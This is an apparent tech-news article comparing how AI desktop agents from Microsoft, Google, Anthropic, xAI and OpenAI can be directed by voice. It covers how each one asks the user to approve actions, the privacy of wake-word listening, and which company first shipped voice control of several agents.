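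Microsoft announced Copilot Actions, an agent feature for Windows, in October 2025. According to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft brings agentic AI to Windows 11 with Copilot Actions*, the agent has its own account and desktop on the user's PC. It can use Windows programs while the user works on something else, and the user can watch its progress.

Neither arrangement protects the user's online accounts. A Bot working from a computer in the cloud can still send a client the wrong invoice.

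Since July, users of Google's Gemini app for Mac have been able to highlight text, files or images and say what they want done with them. In one example from Google's *Gemini for macOS adds new natural language capabilities*, Gemini reads a dog's vet files and summarizes its medical history in an email to the kennel. Highlighting the files shows Gemini which ones the user means. Google's examples all involve producing or editing text and images, which is much less than operating a program through many steps. The app can also capture the screen when the user presses both Command keys, the same shortcut that ChatGPT uses for Appshots.

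### Who has to say yes

In voice mode, Claude asks for permission before it uses a connected tool. For computer use, the user has to approve each program in a prompt on the screen. Anthropic doesn't specify whether a spoken "yes" is enough to let Claude move the meeting, which is also unclear for ChatGPT's desktop app.

xAI lets users set approval rules for each Bot, according to *A deep dive into Grok Bot*. In a Tesla, 杨 reports, drivers can reply to emails and order coffee without using their hands. If so, xAI either accepts spoken approval for these actions or doesn't require approval at all. This is much more convenient than ChatGPT on a phone, where a driver's email would have to wait for a tap on the screen. It also means that a misheard order is more likely to go through.

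xAI presents less checking as one of the benefits. In its August announcement, a sales employee says that a Bot makes him two to three times as efficient because it works "without me verifying and reviewing". Some of that gain comes from skipping the review, so the estimate doesn't include the cost of any mistakes he hasn't noticed.

### Starting Copilot without the keyboard

Windows users can turn on a setting that lets them start a conversation with Copilot by saying "Hey Copilot". ChatGPT's desktop app doesn't offer this, according to OpenAI's launch instructions. Starting a conversation by voice would be especially helpful to someone who can't use their hands.

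Microsoft says the PC itself listens for the wake phrase, using ten seconds of audio held in memory and never stored. It sends sound to Microsoft only after it detects the phrase. Microsoft also promises not to store audio of the conversation that follows, whereas OpenAI keeps recordings of Live conversations for 30 days. The phrase doesn't work while the screen is locked or another program is playing sound.

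A voice conversation with Copilot ends after a minute without speech. This prevents Copilot from being left listening by accident, but it would be a nuisance for someone waiting ten minutes for an agent to finish.

Microsoft's current page lists several uses for "Hey Copilot", including summarizing a calendar, sorting an inbox, drafting replies and searching. It doesn't mention moving a meeting or operating programs, so it is uncertain how much of Copilot Actions a user can reach by voice today.

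### Was OpenAI first?

Noqta wrote in July that voice control of agents was something "neither rival had shipped on the desktop". For a live conversation that directs several agents, this seems to have been true of all four companies:

- **Anthropic:** Claude's voice mode worked only in ordinary chats. A guide that came out after the July update, Anthropic's *How to choose between voice mode and dictation*, lists only dictation for Cowork and Claude Code.
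- **Google:** Gemini Live was still missing from the Mac app on 30 June, when Android Authority reported that Google was testing it there.
- **xAI:** Grok Bot came out on 11 August.
- **Microsoft:** Copilot Actions was an early attempt to have an AI system operate a PC, but Microsoft didn't present it as a way to direct several agents.

The claim is weaker if "voice control" includes dictation. A programmer could dictate instructions to one Claude Code session and then to another, although Claude would reply in text. Microsoft also brought voice and computer control together before OpenAI did, announcing "Hey Copilot" alongside Copilot Actions nine months before desktop Voice.

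On 16 September, Anthropic began to introduce a version of Claude that combines ordinary chat with Cowork. Anthropic says voice mode works in any conversation in this version, including one where Claude is carrying out a task. Cowork can also split a task into parts that run at the same time, so a user can talk to Claude on the desktop while several parts are under way. But Anthropic doesn't describe a way to start and redirect separate conversations from a single spoken one, as ChatGPT users can with threads. ChatGPT's lead is clearer among programmers, because Claude Code still has only dictation.

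xAI may have come closer. Grok Bot has a desktop app, and its users can run several Bots in parallel with another Bot managing them. In October it was also using Grok Voice 3.0 for a voice mode. If that mode works with the managing Bot in the desktop app, one spoken conversation can direct a whole team. xAI's announcements make each of these features plain, but not the combination. An update in November, which SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) describes, also lets Bots join video calls.

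ChatGPT would still differ because it can direct agents that use the files and programs on the user's own computer. This matters for the old booking program but much less for a meeting in Google Calendar.

### OpenAI's planned speaker

Forlini, citing Bloomberg, reports that the home speaker OpenAI is planning will also be a conversation partner. That doesn't necessarily mean people will be able to direct agents through the speaker.

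If they can, approvals will be a problem. If the speaker has no screen, OpenAI will have to send the approval request to another device or start accepting a spoken "yes", which in a home could come from a child or the television.
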